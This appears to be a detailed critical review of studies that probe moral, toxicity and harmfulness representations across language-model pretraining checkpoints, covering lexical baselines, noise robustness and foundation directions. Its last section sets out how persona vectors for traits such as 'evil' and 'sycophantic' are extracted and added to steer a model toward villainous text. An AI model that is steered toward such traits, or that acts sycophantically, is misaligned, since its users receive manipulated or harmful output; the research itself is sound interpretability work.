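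The moral probes therefore share something that these other probes don't, and the contrast between marked and unmarked text doesn't fully explain it. But as the paper notes, it doesn't test the most important comparison here, with sentences that are emotional but not moral. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses a more demanding contrast, between moral violations and breaches of social convention. It finds that the foundations are separable in base models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Because these are all finished models, the result can't show when the separation arose.

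### The vocabulary objection

The most serious objection to the reported order is that the four onsets follow the order of the lexical floors, as the last column of the table above shows. The more accurately a word-count classifier labels a set, the earlier that set's onset. The curves may therefore show only how easily each set's vocabulary gives away the labels, not when the model acquires different kinds of knowledge.

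Reblitz-Richardson raises this objection and accepts it for the onsets, calling their order a description of lexical accessibility. Four sets are too few to establish the link (two unrelated orderings of four things match one time in 24), but there is a plausible mechanism. A probe trained on a few hundred sentences can do well as soon as the model produces similar activations for "betrayed", "cheated" and "humiliated". Which words appear in similar contexts is among the easiest things for a model to learn from text.

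The problem is worse when each probe is compared with its own floor, the accuracy that word counts alone achieve. At onset, the moral-word probe's accuracy is 0.76, which is 10 points below its floor. The sentiment probe, at 0.79, is also just below its floor. The context probe is 8 points above its floor when it reaches 0.70, and the grammar probe is 13 points above its floor.

If onset were defined as the first checkpoint where a probe beats the word-count classifier, the moral-word probe would reach it somewhere between step 1,000 and step 4,000, when its accuracy is 0.94. On the transfer test described below, the context probe already beats the word-count classifier at step 2,000, so the 4,000-step gap might disappear. This definition is not obviously better, because the classifier and the probes learn differently, and a probe could well be using more than words while scoring below the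 classifier. But the gap is a weak basis for a theory of stages because it depends so much on how onset is defined.

Evidence from a fully trained model also suggests that probes for loaded concepts rely on vocabulary. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the output of several probes back to features, recurring patterns in the activations that respond to particular kinds of text. A handful of word-level features in the early layers largely explain the toxicity probe's confidence. For the sentiment probe, the most heavily weighted feature is active on 87 of 100 prompts and responds almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it identifies a text as a review without indicating whether the reviewer liked the film. A moral probe could similarly detect that a sentence concerns morality without distinguishing right from wrong.

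### Transfer to an unfamiliar kind of sentence

Reblitz-Richardson's reply to the objection relies on the transfer test, in which a probe is trained on three of the four types of context pair and tested on the fourth. *Motive* pairs vary the purpose of an act, *target* pairs vary the person it affects, *consequence* pairs vary its result, and *role* pairs vary the standing or treatment of someone involved.

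On the finished model, the probe averages 0.848 when tested on a type left out of its training, compared with 0.598 for word counts. Its scores range from 0.80 to 0.91 depending on which type is left out. When it trains and tests on all four types together, with pairs kept intact, the best layer reaches 0.858, so the probe loses only about 0.01 on an unfamiliar type. The plateau of 0.77 is lower than 0.858 because it averages all 16 layers, including several where the distinction is hard to read.

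The finished model has been through mid-training on instruction data, so on its own this result says nothing about ordinary pretraining or about timing. Reblitz-Richardson therefore repeated the transfer test on all 37 early checkpoints:

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 | 0.78 |
| 9,000 | 18.9 | about 0.82 |
| 36,000 | 75.5 | 0.83 |

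Probe accuracy passes 0.70 by step 3,000 and hardly changes between steps 9,000 and 36,000. The finished model, trained on more than 50 times as much text as the step 36,000 checkpoint, is only about two percentage points more accurate. The layers where the distinction is easiest to detect settle in the middle of the network, at layers 8 to 10, for the rest of the early run.

I find this curve the most informative in the study. The word-count classifier stays near 0.60 on the same test, so the rise can't come from recognizing words that appeared in the probe's training sentences. Whatever the probe detects is absent from the random network and mostly present after training on 19 billion tokens of ordinary text.

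The probe could still be using the shortcut described earlier, learning only that unpleasant words mark the worse act. Reblitz-Richardson's appendix prints two example pairs of each type, and in six of the eight the better act has the more pleasant word, such as "protect" versus "humiliate", "welcome" versus "unwelcome", or "safe" versus "hurt".

The two exceptions are the printed target pairs: the loaf for a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, and a woman's coat for a "shivering child" or a "bored heir". A probe that had learned only "pleasant word, better act" from the other three types should often get such pairs backwards. But every type, including this one, scored at least 0.80 when left out. If most of the 50 target pairs resemble the two printed ones, this is good evidence against that shortcut.

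This argument depends heavily on how the probe was scored. Reblitz-Richardson flipped the word-count classifier's predictions when they were mostly wrong. The paper doesn't describe doing this for the probe, but if the probe's predictions were also flipped, a probe that was consistently backwards on target pairs would have scored well too. The unflipped score for each type would show whether this happened.

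### The role-reversal pairs

Reblitz-Richardson treats the fourth type, role reversal, as the decisive case. These pairs have the lowest lexical floor, at 0.57, compared with 0.64 for motive, 0.61 for consequence and 0.59 for target. A probe reaches 0.85 on them when its training data includes other role-reversal pairs and 0.81 when it doesn't. According to the paper, the same components appear on both sides of each pair, so the probe must be using context to detect moral valence.

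The two printed examples don't support this very well. One is "The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent prisoner from prison", and its partner replaces "innocent" with "guilty". The judge takes a gift and frees a prisoner in both sentences, so nobody's role changes, and the only difference is a word that is obviously positive or negative. The labels are also debatable, since a judge who takes a gift to free an innocent person is still taking a bribe.

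In the other pair, a senator adds an amendment "to protect the whistleblowers from retaliation" or "to expose the whistleblowers to legal retaliation". Again, the roles stay the same, a verb changes, and the more pleasant word belongs to the better act. A probe could classify both pairs correctly from the words "innocent", "guilty", "protect" and "expose" alone.

The lexical floor is low because, with 50 pairs and many different contrast words, a word like "guilty" often doesn't appear in the word-count classifier's training pairs. A probe can still generalize to it from other negative words. The low floor therefore shows that the exact words rarely repeat, but they may still have a moral slant.

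A real role reversal would use the same words on both sides. An invented example is "The judge freed the innocent man and jailed the guilty one" and "The judge freed the guilty man and jailed the innocent one". Because the word counts are identical, a word-count classifier would score exactly 50 percent on such pairs, and so would a probe on the average of the model's initial word vectors. Any accuracy above chance would have to come from how the model combines words in order. Testing a few dozen such pairs on the same 37 checkpoints would give stronger evidence of contextual moral knowledge than the existing role pairs do.

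### Abrupt words, gradual context?

Reblitz-Richardson also proposes that the two kinds of distinction emerge at different speeds. Moral words and sentiment reportedly go from chance to their plateau within a single 1,000-step interval, while moral context and grammar take 3,000 to 5,000 steps to rise past the threshold. Reblitz-Richardson suggests this is because a model can pick up local word statistics all at once but learns to combine several words gradually.

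The published numbers show accuracy rising over several thousand steps, with less than half of the gain in the first 1,000. In the paper's table for moral words, accuracy is 0.59 at step 0, 0.73 at step 1,000 and 0.94 at step 4,000. (The onset table gives 0.76 at step 1,000, probably because these runs didn't fix the random seed for the probes' starting weights.) The follow-up paper, which fixes the seed and averages over separate probes for the six foundations, reports 0.51 at step 0, 0.73 at step 1,000, 0.87 at step 2,000 and 0.97 at step 5,000.

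The different ceilings exaggerate the contrast too, just as they affect onsets. Measured as shares of the total climb, the two curves look more alike:

| Step | Moral or neutral: accuracy | Share of climb | Better or worse act, transfer test: accuracy | Share of climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0% | 0.55 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 78% | 0.67 | 42% |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 100% | 0.78 | 82% |

The moral-or-neutral curve reaches its halfway point at about step 1,000, and the transfer curve reaches its halfway point between steps 2,000 and 3,000. Probes still detect context later, but the gap is about 1,500 steps, or 3 billion tokens, rather than 4,000 steps.

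The curves are also compatible with a single kind of learning at two speeds, rather than one distinction emerging suddenly and the other gradually. The probes' remaining improvement halves roughly every 1,000 steps for moral words and roughly every 2,000 for context. I wouldn't put much weight on these exact rates, because many other curves would fit so few points and the two series come from slightly different procedures.

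A continuous measure also suggests that the change is gradual. The average similarity between the six foundation directions rises from 0.06 at step 0 to 0.18 at step 1,000, 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, taking several checkpoints to reach its peak. This measure has no threshold that could make a gradual change look sudden.

What happens before step 1,000 is unknown, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that sampling every 1,000 steps can't establish a true discontinuity. Step 1,000 also falls in the middle of the period when the learning rate is rising, so equal numbers of steps don't represent equal amounts of learning.

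Running the moral-word pairs on Pythia's closely spaced checkpoints from before step 1,000 could show whether the rise has a sudden part. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models acquire other aspects of language, uses all of these checkpoints, whereas its first OLMo-2 7B checkpoint is at step 1,000. The context pairs may be harder to use on Pythia, since its small models are weak at some tasks. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tried its own test on six checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B and got chance performance at every one, so the results gave no information about order.

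*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the broader pattern without starting from chosen concepts. It used crosscoders, which find features common to several checkpoints, so that researchers can follow one feature through training. It found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, and that more complex patterns emerge later. That fits an order in which charged words come before context. It also suggests that the timing may have little to do with morality, because if most features begin to form together, moral ones presumably do too.

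### The six foundations

It would be interesting to know whether a model picks up care before loyalty, or authority before fairness. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate probes for the six foundations on all 37 checkpoints, and the first few rows of results look like an answer. The table gives the number of test sentences, out of 16, that the best layer classified correctly:

| Foundation | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
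|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 11 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Liberty | 11 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Care | 11 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Fairness | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Sanctity | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Loyalty | 10 | 10 | 15 | 16 |

Probe accuracy reaches 100 percent for authority at step 1,000, for care and fairness at step 2,000, and for the others at step 3,000. Reblitz-Richardson rightly declines to interpret this as a sequence. At step 1,000, the probe classifies only two more sentences correctly for authority than for care. Scores also drop by one sentence for liberty between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and for care between steps 2,000 and 3,000, presumably not because the model forgot anything. According to the follow-up paper, even a perfect score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79 percent.

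Taking the best of 16 layers also inflates the scores. With random guessing, each layer would get 8 right on average, but the best of 16 independent layers would average about 11.5. Guessing would therefore produce scores like the 10 to 12 seen at step 0. It would also produce scores like those for loyalty (10), fairness (12) and sanctity (12) at step 1,000.

The gap between authority and loyalty at step 1,000, 16 against 10, is harder to dismiss. If the 16 sentences were independent and these were the only two foundations, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. But this is the largest gap among 15 possible comparisons, and the two sentences in a minimal pair are not independent. The result also comes from a single split into training and test sentences, and authority might lead because its sentences contain more common or more distinctive words.

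The choice of sentences has already skewed one result. In an earlier version of the data set, the probe for liberty was unstable across checkpoints. The instability went away after Reblitz-Richardson removed neutral sentences that turned out to carry some moral content. A reliable test of the order in which the foundations become detectable would need a few hundred sentence pairs for each foundation, matched for word frequency, and several training runs. The current evidence supports only the claim that all six become easy to detect by about step 3,000.

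### Toxicity and harmfulness in other models

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already probed checkpoints for five related concepts in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*: truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and robustness to typing errors. They trained probes on all 32 layers of all 360 Amber checkpoints. The toxicity data consist of toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, and much of the toxicity is implicit. For all five concepts, probe accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated for the rest of training, with the middle layers generally doing best. The researchers saw a similar early pattern in the first 60 checkpoints they used from the original OLMo 7B.

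This agrees with the OLMo-2 result that probes succeed early and then stop improving. It doesn't help answer the vocabulary objection, because Qian and colleagues report no words-only baseline. It also doesn't help establish the order, because Amber's checkpoints are too far apart. In OLMo-2 1B, the entire rise in moral context takes about 19 billion tokens, which would fit within Amber's first six checkpoints.

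Qian and colleagues ran into the spacing problem in a second analysis, when they estimated how much information about the input carries through to later layers. With the published checkpoints, this quantity seemed only to fall. Suspecting that they had missed something, they restarted Amber's training from random weights, saved checkpoints more often within the first chunk of data, and found an initial rise that the public checkpoints don't show.

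A 2026 project on harmfulness studied 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from step 0 to the finished chat model. The researchers used ordinary harmless prompts and harmful prompts in seven categories, including violence, hate speech, financial crime and privacy violation. For each category and checkpoint, they averaged the activations at one middle layer separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored each direction by how often a random harmful prompt lies further along it than a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

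At step 0, before any training, the scores were already close to perfect. A random network can't have a concept of harm, so the directions must have been exploiting differences in wording between the two collections of prompts. The project then tried several harder tests:

- With test prompts rewritten in different vocabulary, some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at early checkpoints. Violence and privacy stayed near the ceiling even at step 0, so other cues remained.
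- With harmful prompts compared against cleaned-up versions of the same prompts, the random network scored near chance and later checkpoints did progressively better.
- When the researchers also paraphrased the cleaned-up versions, high early scores came back, because the two groups now differed in sentence structure.

This is the most extreme form of the vocabulary objection. Depending on the test, the same model could be credited with detecting harm at step 0 or only after a good deal of training. Reblitz-Richardson's minimal pairs reduce this problem by keeping the two sentences nearly identical, so the moral-word probe starts much closer to chance, at 0.59.

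The harmfulness results do agree with the OLMo-2 results on two points. The relation between each category and harm in general changes most in the first few thousand steps and is fairly stable afterward, and the categories develop almost together, as the moral foundations seem to. Usable directions may take longer to form. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked across pretraining but did poorly on post-trained versions of the model, while those from about step 80,000 onward worked on both. This comparison used the original, easily exploited test, so step 80,000 is only a rough estimate.

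Toxicity and harmfulness are different from moral norms. A toxicity label describes how a text speaks about people, and a harmfulness label in this project marks a request that an assistant should perhaps refuse. "She lied to her parents to humiliate her younger brother today" is neither a slur nor a request, yet most people would condemn the act. Likewise, a sober historical account of a massacre describes terrible wrongs without being toxic. Both labels also mark whether something bad is present, which makes them closer to Reblitz-Richardson's moral-word set than to the context set. They add to the evidence that models separate loaded text from neutral text early, but not to the evidence about right and wrong.

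The early OLMo-2 1B run is still the main source on when probes first detect moral distinctions. Reblitz-Richardson also applied the moral-word probe, but not the context probe, to 20 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B spread over 1.4 million steps. The evidence for the order in which probes detect the two distinctions therefore comes from one training run of one small model. In that run, accuracy on moral words barely changes after step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson turned to a measure that does change, the amount of noise a probe can withstand.

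## What changes after probe accuracy levels off

Probe accuracy on moral words levels off at about step 4,000 in OLMo-2 1B, but the model could still be changing how it represents those words. Reblitz-Richardson looked for such changes by adding noise to the activations until the probe failed, and by comparing the directions of probes for different moral foundations. Most of the late change in noise tolerance disappears after a correction for the size of the activations. The directions shift a little after accuracy levels off, but it isn't clear how much of that shift is real.

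### Critical noise

Reblitz-Richardson defines critical noise for one layer of one checkpoint as

σ* = the smallest σ at which the probe's accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here h is a test sentence's list of 2,048 activations. ε is a list of 2,048 independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A probe that guesses scores 0.5, so 0.6 is close to failure. The procedure is as follows:

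1. Train the probe on clean activations, as for an ordinary accuracy score.
2. Leave the probe unchanged and add noise to the test sentences' activations, starting at σ = 0.1.
3. Average the accuracy over ten random draws of the noise.
4. Repeat at 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, and record the first level where the average is below 0.6. If the probe never fails, record 100.

A checkpoint's score is the average over its 16 layers. Some experiments use a shorter list of noise levels that stops at 10.

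For a linear probe, critical noise depends on how far sentences are from the boundary. Suppose a sentence is on the correct side, at distance d = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖. Noise moves it toward or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation σ, so it stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every sentence were at the same distance, accuracy would fall to 0.6 when σ reached about 4d. Critical noise can therefore keep rising after accuracy levels off if sentences keep moving away from the boundary. It also rises if many activations carry the same distinction, because the probe can combine them and the noise partly cancels. Critical noise alone can't be used to distinguish these two causes.

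A probe that scores below 0.6 without any noise automatically gets the minimum critical noise, so part of the early rise in critical noise only repeats the rise in accuracy. The noise levels are also roughly a factor of three apart, so a small change in distance can leave a layer's score unchanged or triple it.

### A decline caused by activation size

For moral words, raw critical noise rises at first and then falls for most of the early run:

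| Step | Accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.95 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.95 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

If these numbers are taken at face value, the moral distinction becomes about four times easier to destroy from step 4,000 to step 36,000, and it is much harder to destroy in late layers than in early ones.

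But a fixed amount of noise disturbs small activations more than large ones. If every activation in a layer doubled, the distances to the boundary would double and so would the critical noise, although the layer would carry the same information. Reblitz-Richardson measured activation size by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared activation. It grows about eightfold through the network, from 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late ones. This growth is unsurprising because each OLMo-2 layer adds its output to the list of numbers it receives, as Walsh and colleagues describe. Noise of 0.3 is more than twice the size of a typical early-layer activation but less than a third of a late-layer one.

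Reblitz-Richardson then divided each layer's activations by their root mean square at that checkpoint, retrained the probes and repeated the test. The gap between late and early layers, which had reached 14.7-fold at step 10,000, shrank to between two- and threefold. Average critical noise now rose only slightly, from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. Sentences were therefore about as far from the boundary at the end of this period as at the start, relative to the size of the activations.

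Reblitz-Richardson describes activation size as a problem only for comparisons between layers, and still recommends raw critical noise for comparing checkpoints at the same layer. But the flat curve after rescaling shows that comparisons between checkpoints need the correction too. If each layer's activations had stayed the same size during training, rescaling would have divided that layer's scores by a constant, and the fourfold decline would have remained. The activations must therefore have shrunk by roughly a factor of four.

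The decline in critical noise for moral context looks convincing but is probably an artifact of activation size. Before measuring it, Reblitz-Richardson set a rule for accepting it as real: critical noise had to fall by at least 1.0 between steps 7,000 and 30,000, and by more than the variation between seeds. Over four seeds it fell from 4.65 to 2.46, with a standard deviation of at most 0.84, which easily met both conditions. After rescaling, however, it rises slightly, from 4.1 to 5.9. Using more seeds guards against chance but not against this artifact, because activation size affects every seed in the same way. The paper suggests that critical noise declines because ordinary text doesn't reinforce contextual moral distinctions, but this explanation is probably unnecessary.

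The OLMo-3 7B results don't settle whether moral encoding becomes more robust. Raw critical noise rises from 5.3 at step 353,000 to 6.2 at the last checkpoint, but Reblitz-Richardson capped the noise at 10 and didn't rescale it. In OLMo-2 1B, raw critical noise falls and the rescaled value barely changes. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* nevertheless summarizes the earlier work as showing that moral encoding grows more robust throughout training.

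Rescaling is also an incomplete correction, because it equalizes the size of the activations but not their shape. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while the noise is equally strong in all of them. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that in both OLMo-2 and Pythia, activations spread into more directions for a while and later concentrate in fewer, even as the loss falls almost steadily. Such changes could raise or lower rescaled critical noise, or cancel out a real change, for reasons unrelated to morality. Running the noise test on the sentiment and grammar sentences would help check for this, but Reblitz-Richardson reports critical noise only for the two moral sets.

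### Fine-tuning on fables, moral statements and Darwin

Critical noise is more useful when researchers start from one checkpoint and change only the text that follows. Reblitz-Richardson took OLMo-2 1B at step 1,000, when the moral-word distinction was still forming, and trained three copies further. The first trained on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen. The second trained on moral statements generated from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong". The third trained on Darwin, as a non-moral control. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen.

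Best-layer accuracy on moral words was 0.740 after the fables, 0.750 after the moral statements and 0.750 after Darwin. With 96 test sentences, a difference of 0.01 is one sentence. The starting checkpoint scored about 0.80, so none of the three texts made moral words easier to detect.

Critical noise did differ, at 7.38 after the fables, 6.94 after Darwin and 5.63 after the moral statements. But the copy trained on moral statements also had smaller activations, by about 10 percent on average and 15 to 20 percent in the deep layers. Reblitz-Richardson therefore repeated the experiment, calculating critical noise from the sentences' distances to the boundary instead of trying a few fixed levels. After rescaling, the score was 1.37 for the moral statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the two natural texts. The estimated difference between fables and moral statements was 0.44, with a 95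 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

Most of the relative gap in critical noise remains after rescaling. Before rescaling, the moral statements left critical noise 29 to 37 percent lower than the natural texts did, and afterward 22 to 27 percent lower. Reblitz-Richardson says rescaling removes about two-thirds of the effect, because the difference before rescaling was 1.34, but this compares numbers in different units. Rescaling divides every score by the size of the activations, which averaged about 2.4 here, so the difference would have shrunk even if all three copies had activations of the same size.

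The bigger weakness is that the confidence interval almost includes zero, and it doesn't cover variation between training runs, because each text had only one scored run. If the effect is real, moral content is probably not the cause, because the fables and Darwin gave similar results. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the effect to memorization of the templates. The model's loss on the moral statements fell from 5.5 to 1.0, compared with 4.3 to 4.0 on the fables and 5.0 to 4.4 on Darwin. A fourth copy, trained on repeated non-moral statements like "Granite is hard", would test this explanation. If critical noise fell there too, the cause would be the repetitive format.

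### A mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Both models reach 99.0 percent accuracy on moral words at their best layer, but OLMo-2's average critical noise is 3.81, about four times OLMoE's 0.92.

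Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to the experts' combined output, which is on average 74 times smaller than the output of the corresponding part of OLMo-2. But that figure measures OLMo-2's output before normalization. Walsh and colleagues explain that OLMo-2 normalizes this output before adding it to the rest of the activations, so the figure doesn't describe what the layers pass on.

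Activation size seems to explain much of the fragility. When *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* repeated the comparison for individual moral foundations, rescaling reduced the gap from about 2.3-fold to 1.2-fold. The remaining gap could be larger, because OLMo-2's rescaled score of 10.0 is the test's maximum.

OLMoE's checkpoints show probe accuracy much later in training than the early OLMo-2 checkpoints do. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe on each expert's output at 11 checkpoints, from step 5,000 (20 billion tokens) to step 1.2 million (5 trillion). Average accuracy at the best layer was 92.1 percent at the first checkpoint and 93.7 percent at the last. Accuracy therefore stays roughly level through almost an entire training run in a different architecture, though the first checkpoint comes too late to show the initial rise.

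No expert specialized in moral content at any checkpoint. In the finished model, even the weakest of the 64 experts at the best layer scored 84 percent. Reblitz-Richardson gave all 64 the same activations as input, and those activations already carry the moral distinction, so each expert may score well simply by preserving it.

### The directions of six moral foundations

The cosine similarity between two probe directions doesn't depend on how large the activations are, so it avoids the main problem with critical noise. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, published in August 2026, uses it to test whether a model has one general detector for moral content or a separate one for each of the six moral foundations, such as care and fairness. An average similarity near 1 would mean a single detector, and one near 0 would mean six unrelated detectors. The finished OLMo-2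 1B is in between, with an average of 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of 75 degrees between two directions. If each direction consisted of one shared component and one unique to its foundation, the shared component would account for 26 percent of the direction's squared length.

The average similarity between the foundations' probe directions rises from 0.06 to 0.34 at step 5,000, then declines to 0.29 by step 36,000. Similarity and accuracy rise almost together, although Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement of the foundations settles before accuracy finishes improving. At step 1,000, similarity has completed 43 percent of its rise and accuracy 48 percent. At step 2,000, the figures are 89 and 78 percent. The method also links the two measures, because a probe's direction is close to random until the probe finds the distinction, and random directions in a 2,048-dimensional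 space are nearly perpendicular.

The decline after step 5,000 is more interesting because accuracy is then flat at 0.96 to 0.98. The model may be slowly separating the foundations from one another after learning to detect each one, which would be a real change that accuracy doesn't measure.

The decline is small compared with the known errors, though. In an earlier version of the analysis, Reblitz-Richardson hadn't fixed the random seed for the probes, and the average jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38 from checkpoint to checkpoint, a swing twice the size of the decline. Fixing the seed removed the jumps, but the study doesn't show that a different fixed seed would give the same decline.

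Each direction also comes from only 64 training sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson refit the finished model's probes on resampled sentences, the new directions had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals in the more stable layers. If the estimates became noisier during training, their similarity to one another would fall even if the model's representation of morality stayed the same. Repeating the measurement at each checkpoint with many seeds and resampled sentences would take little compute and show whether the decline is real.

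### Is the shared component moral?

The six non-moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson built for comparison have an average similarity of only 0.013, but this figure depends on how they were built. When six non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences for contrast, their average similarity rose to 0.53. Each direction points from neutral text toward a distinctive kind of text, so using the same neutral sentences gives all the directions a common component. The moral probes avoid this because every moral sentence has its own neutral partner.

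The same problem weakens a replication in the study. Reblitz-Richardson derived new directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 published moral vignettes and again found positive similarities between them. But these directions share one neutral baseline, so positive similarities would be likely whatever the vignettes were about. The new directions do have weak positive similarities to the original ones, from 0.07 to 0.21.

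The comparison with 0.013 is also an easier test than it looks, because the moral foundations are six varieties of one thing, while the non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, have little to do with one another. Six kinds of illness or six kinds of weather might also share a component. The result establishes only that the moral directions have more in common than those of a set of unrelated concepts.

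Their common feature could still be emotional tone. A set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral partners would test this, but the study leaves that control for later work.

Two other studies give good reason to run this test. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, found a direction for emotional valence in open models, and adding it to the activations made responses to neutral prompts more positive. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that describing a narrator's unrelated emotions can reverse up to 20 percent of models' yes-or-no moral judgments. Positive emotions made models judge acts more acceptable and negative emotions less so, and the effects were largest in the least capable models.

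*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* comes closer to controlling for tone because it compares moral violations with breaches of convention, which are also negative. But in some base models the separation was only slightly better than chance, and moral violations tend to be more upsetting than bad manners, so tone could still contribute to the separation.

The 0.013 also doesn't measure how close the moral directions are to the non-moral ones, because it only compares non-moral directions with one another. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested for such overlap with sentences that varied independently in morality and grammar. People's ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the chat model Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children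 at a rest stop −3.8. Inside the model, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of up to 0.75. A direction that separates moral sentences can therefore represent good and bad more generally, though not every model showed this and the study didn't cover pretraining checkpoints.

### A test that could not succeed

Moral foundations theory predicts that the foundations form two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. If a model organizes morality this way, directions for foundations in the same group should be more similar than directions for foundations in different groups.

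*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tests the prediction by comparing the theory's grouping with every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten possible divisions, so even if the theory's fit best, the p-value would be 0.10. The test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, as the study acknowledges.

The similarities are more informative than the test. At layer 7 of the finished model, they average 0.265 within the predicted groups and 0.260 between them. The theory's division ranks no higher than fourth of the ten possible divisions at any layer. Any difference in these data is tiny, though this doesn't prove that the groups are absent. A better test would resample the sentences to put a confidence interval on that difference, since the result wouldn't depend on the number of possible divisions.

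The study proposes a link between care and sanctity in place of the theory's groups, because its clustering method puts the two together at 10 of 16 layers. It suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. Yet care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair in all three of its printed similarity tables, which cover layers 0, 7 and 15. At layer 15, the strongest similarities are between authority and loyalty (0.415) and between authority and liberty (0.393). Shared subject matter could explain the similarity between authority and liberty, since sentences about authority and about oppression both tend to mention people in power.

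### Dilemmas

The same study trained probes on dilemmas, in which two foundations conflict. In one example, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. There are 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, and each dilemma is matched with a neutral counterpart.

If the model represents this kind of dilemma as a combination of care and authority, the dilemma's direction should lie partly in the plane containing the care and authority directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured the share of the dilemma direction's squared length that lies in that plane, and did the same for other pairs of foundations. Averaged over layers and dilemma types, the share is 9.1 percent for the plane of the two foundations in conflict, 3.9 percent for planes of unrelated foundations and about 0.1 percent for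 a random direction. The difference between the first two is 5.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3.7 to 6.9, so dilemma directions reflect the foundations involved.

Reblitz-Richardson interprets the other 90 percent as mostly a representation of the conflict itself, and argues that the model represents two competing claims without resolving them, but the data don't support that conclusion. The remainder could equally come from the longer, more narrative style of the dilemmas, which Reblitz-Richardson identifies as a major influence, or from estimating each direction with only 16 pairs of sentences. The two foundations contribute about equally to the part inside the plane, but a text that mentioned both concerns without any conflict might give the same result. Testing stories in which care and authority favor the same act would separate these possibilities. Reblitz-Richardson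 ran the dilemma probes only on finished models, so it is also unknown when in pretraining this pattern appears.

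## What models say when prompted or steered at each checkpoint

A probe can find moral information in a checkpoint's activations even if the model never uses it to produce text. There is much less evidence about models' use of this information than about its presence. The main study that tracks use through pretraining concerns character traits such as "evil" rather than moral verdicts. It finds that researchers could steer OLMo-3 7B toward villainous text after about 13 billion tokens of pretraining. Another study gets accurate moral labels from finished base models that do badly on ordinary questions. No one seems to have published a curve showing how prompted moral verdicts change over pretraining.

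### How a persona vector works

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied four traits: evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that goes with one such trait. Earlier researchers extracted these vectors from chat models by instructing them to play a part. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them a description to continue instead. For evil, the procedure is as follows:

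1. Write five pairs of descriptions of a man called Alex. In one half of each pair he wants others to suffer, and in the other he has a strong ethical compass.
2. Follow each description with one of 20 openings, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and let the checkpoint continue for up to 64 tokens.
3. Have another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, score each continuation from 0 to 100 for how well it shows the intended character and for coherence. Keep only continuations that pass 50 on both.
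4. At one layer, average the activations over the generated tokens, separately for the evil and the good continuations. The persona vector v is the first average minus the second.

Steering adds this vector back while the model writes. At the chosen layer, the activations h for each new token become

h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer and c sets the strength. Scaling by μ makes the push equally large, in relative terms, at every checkpoint. This avoids the problem of changing activation size that distorted raw critical noise. For evil in OLMo-3, c is 0.5, so the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector.

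The test uses 20 new openings that don't describe Alex, and the model continues each one ten times. The steering effect is the average trait score with the vector minus the average score without it.

### Four traits over pretraining

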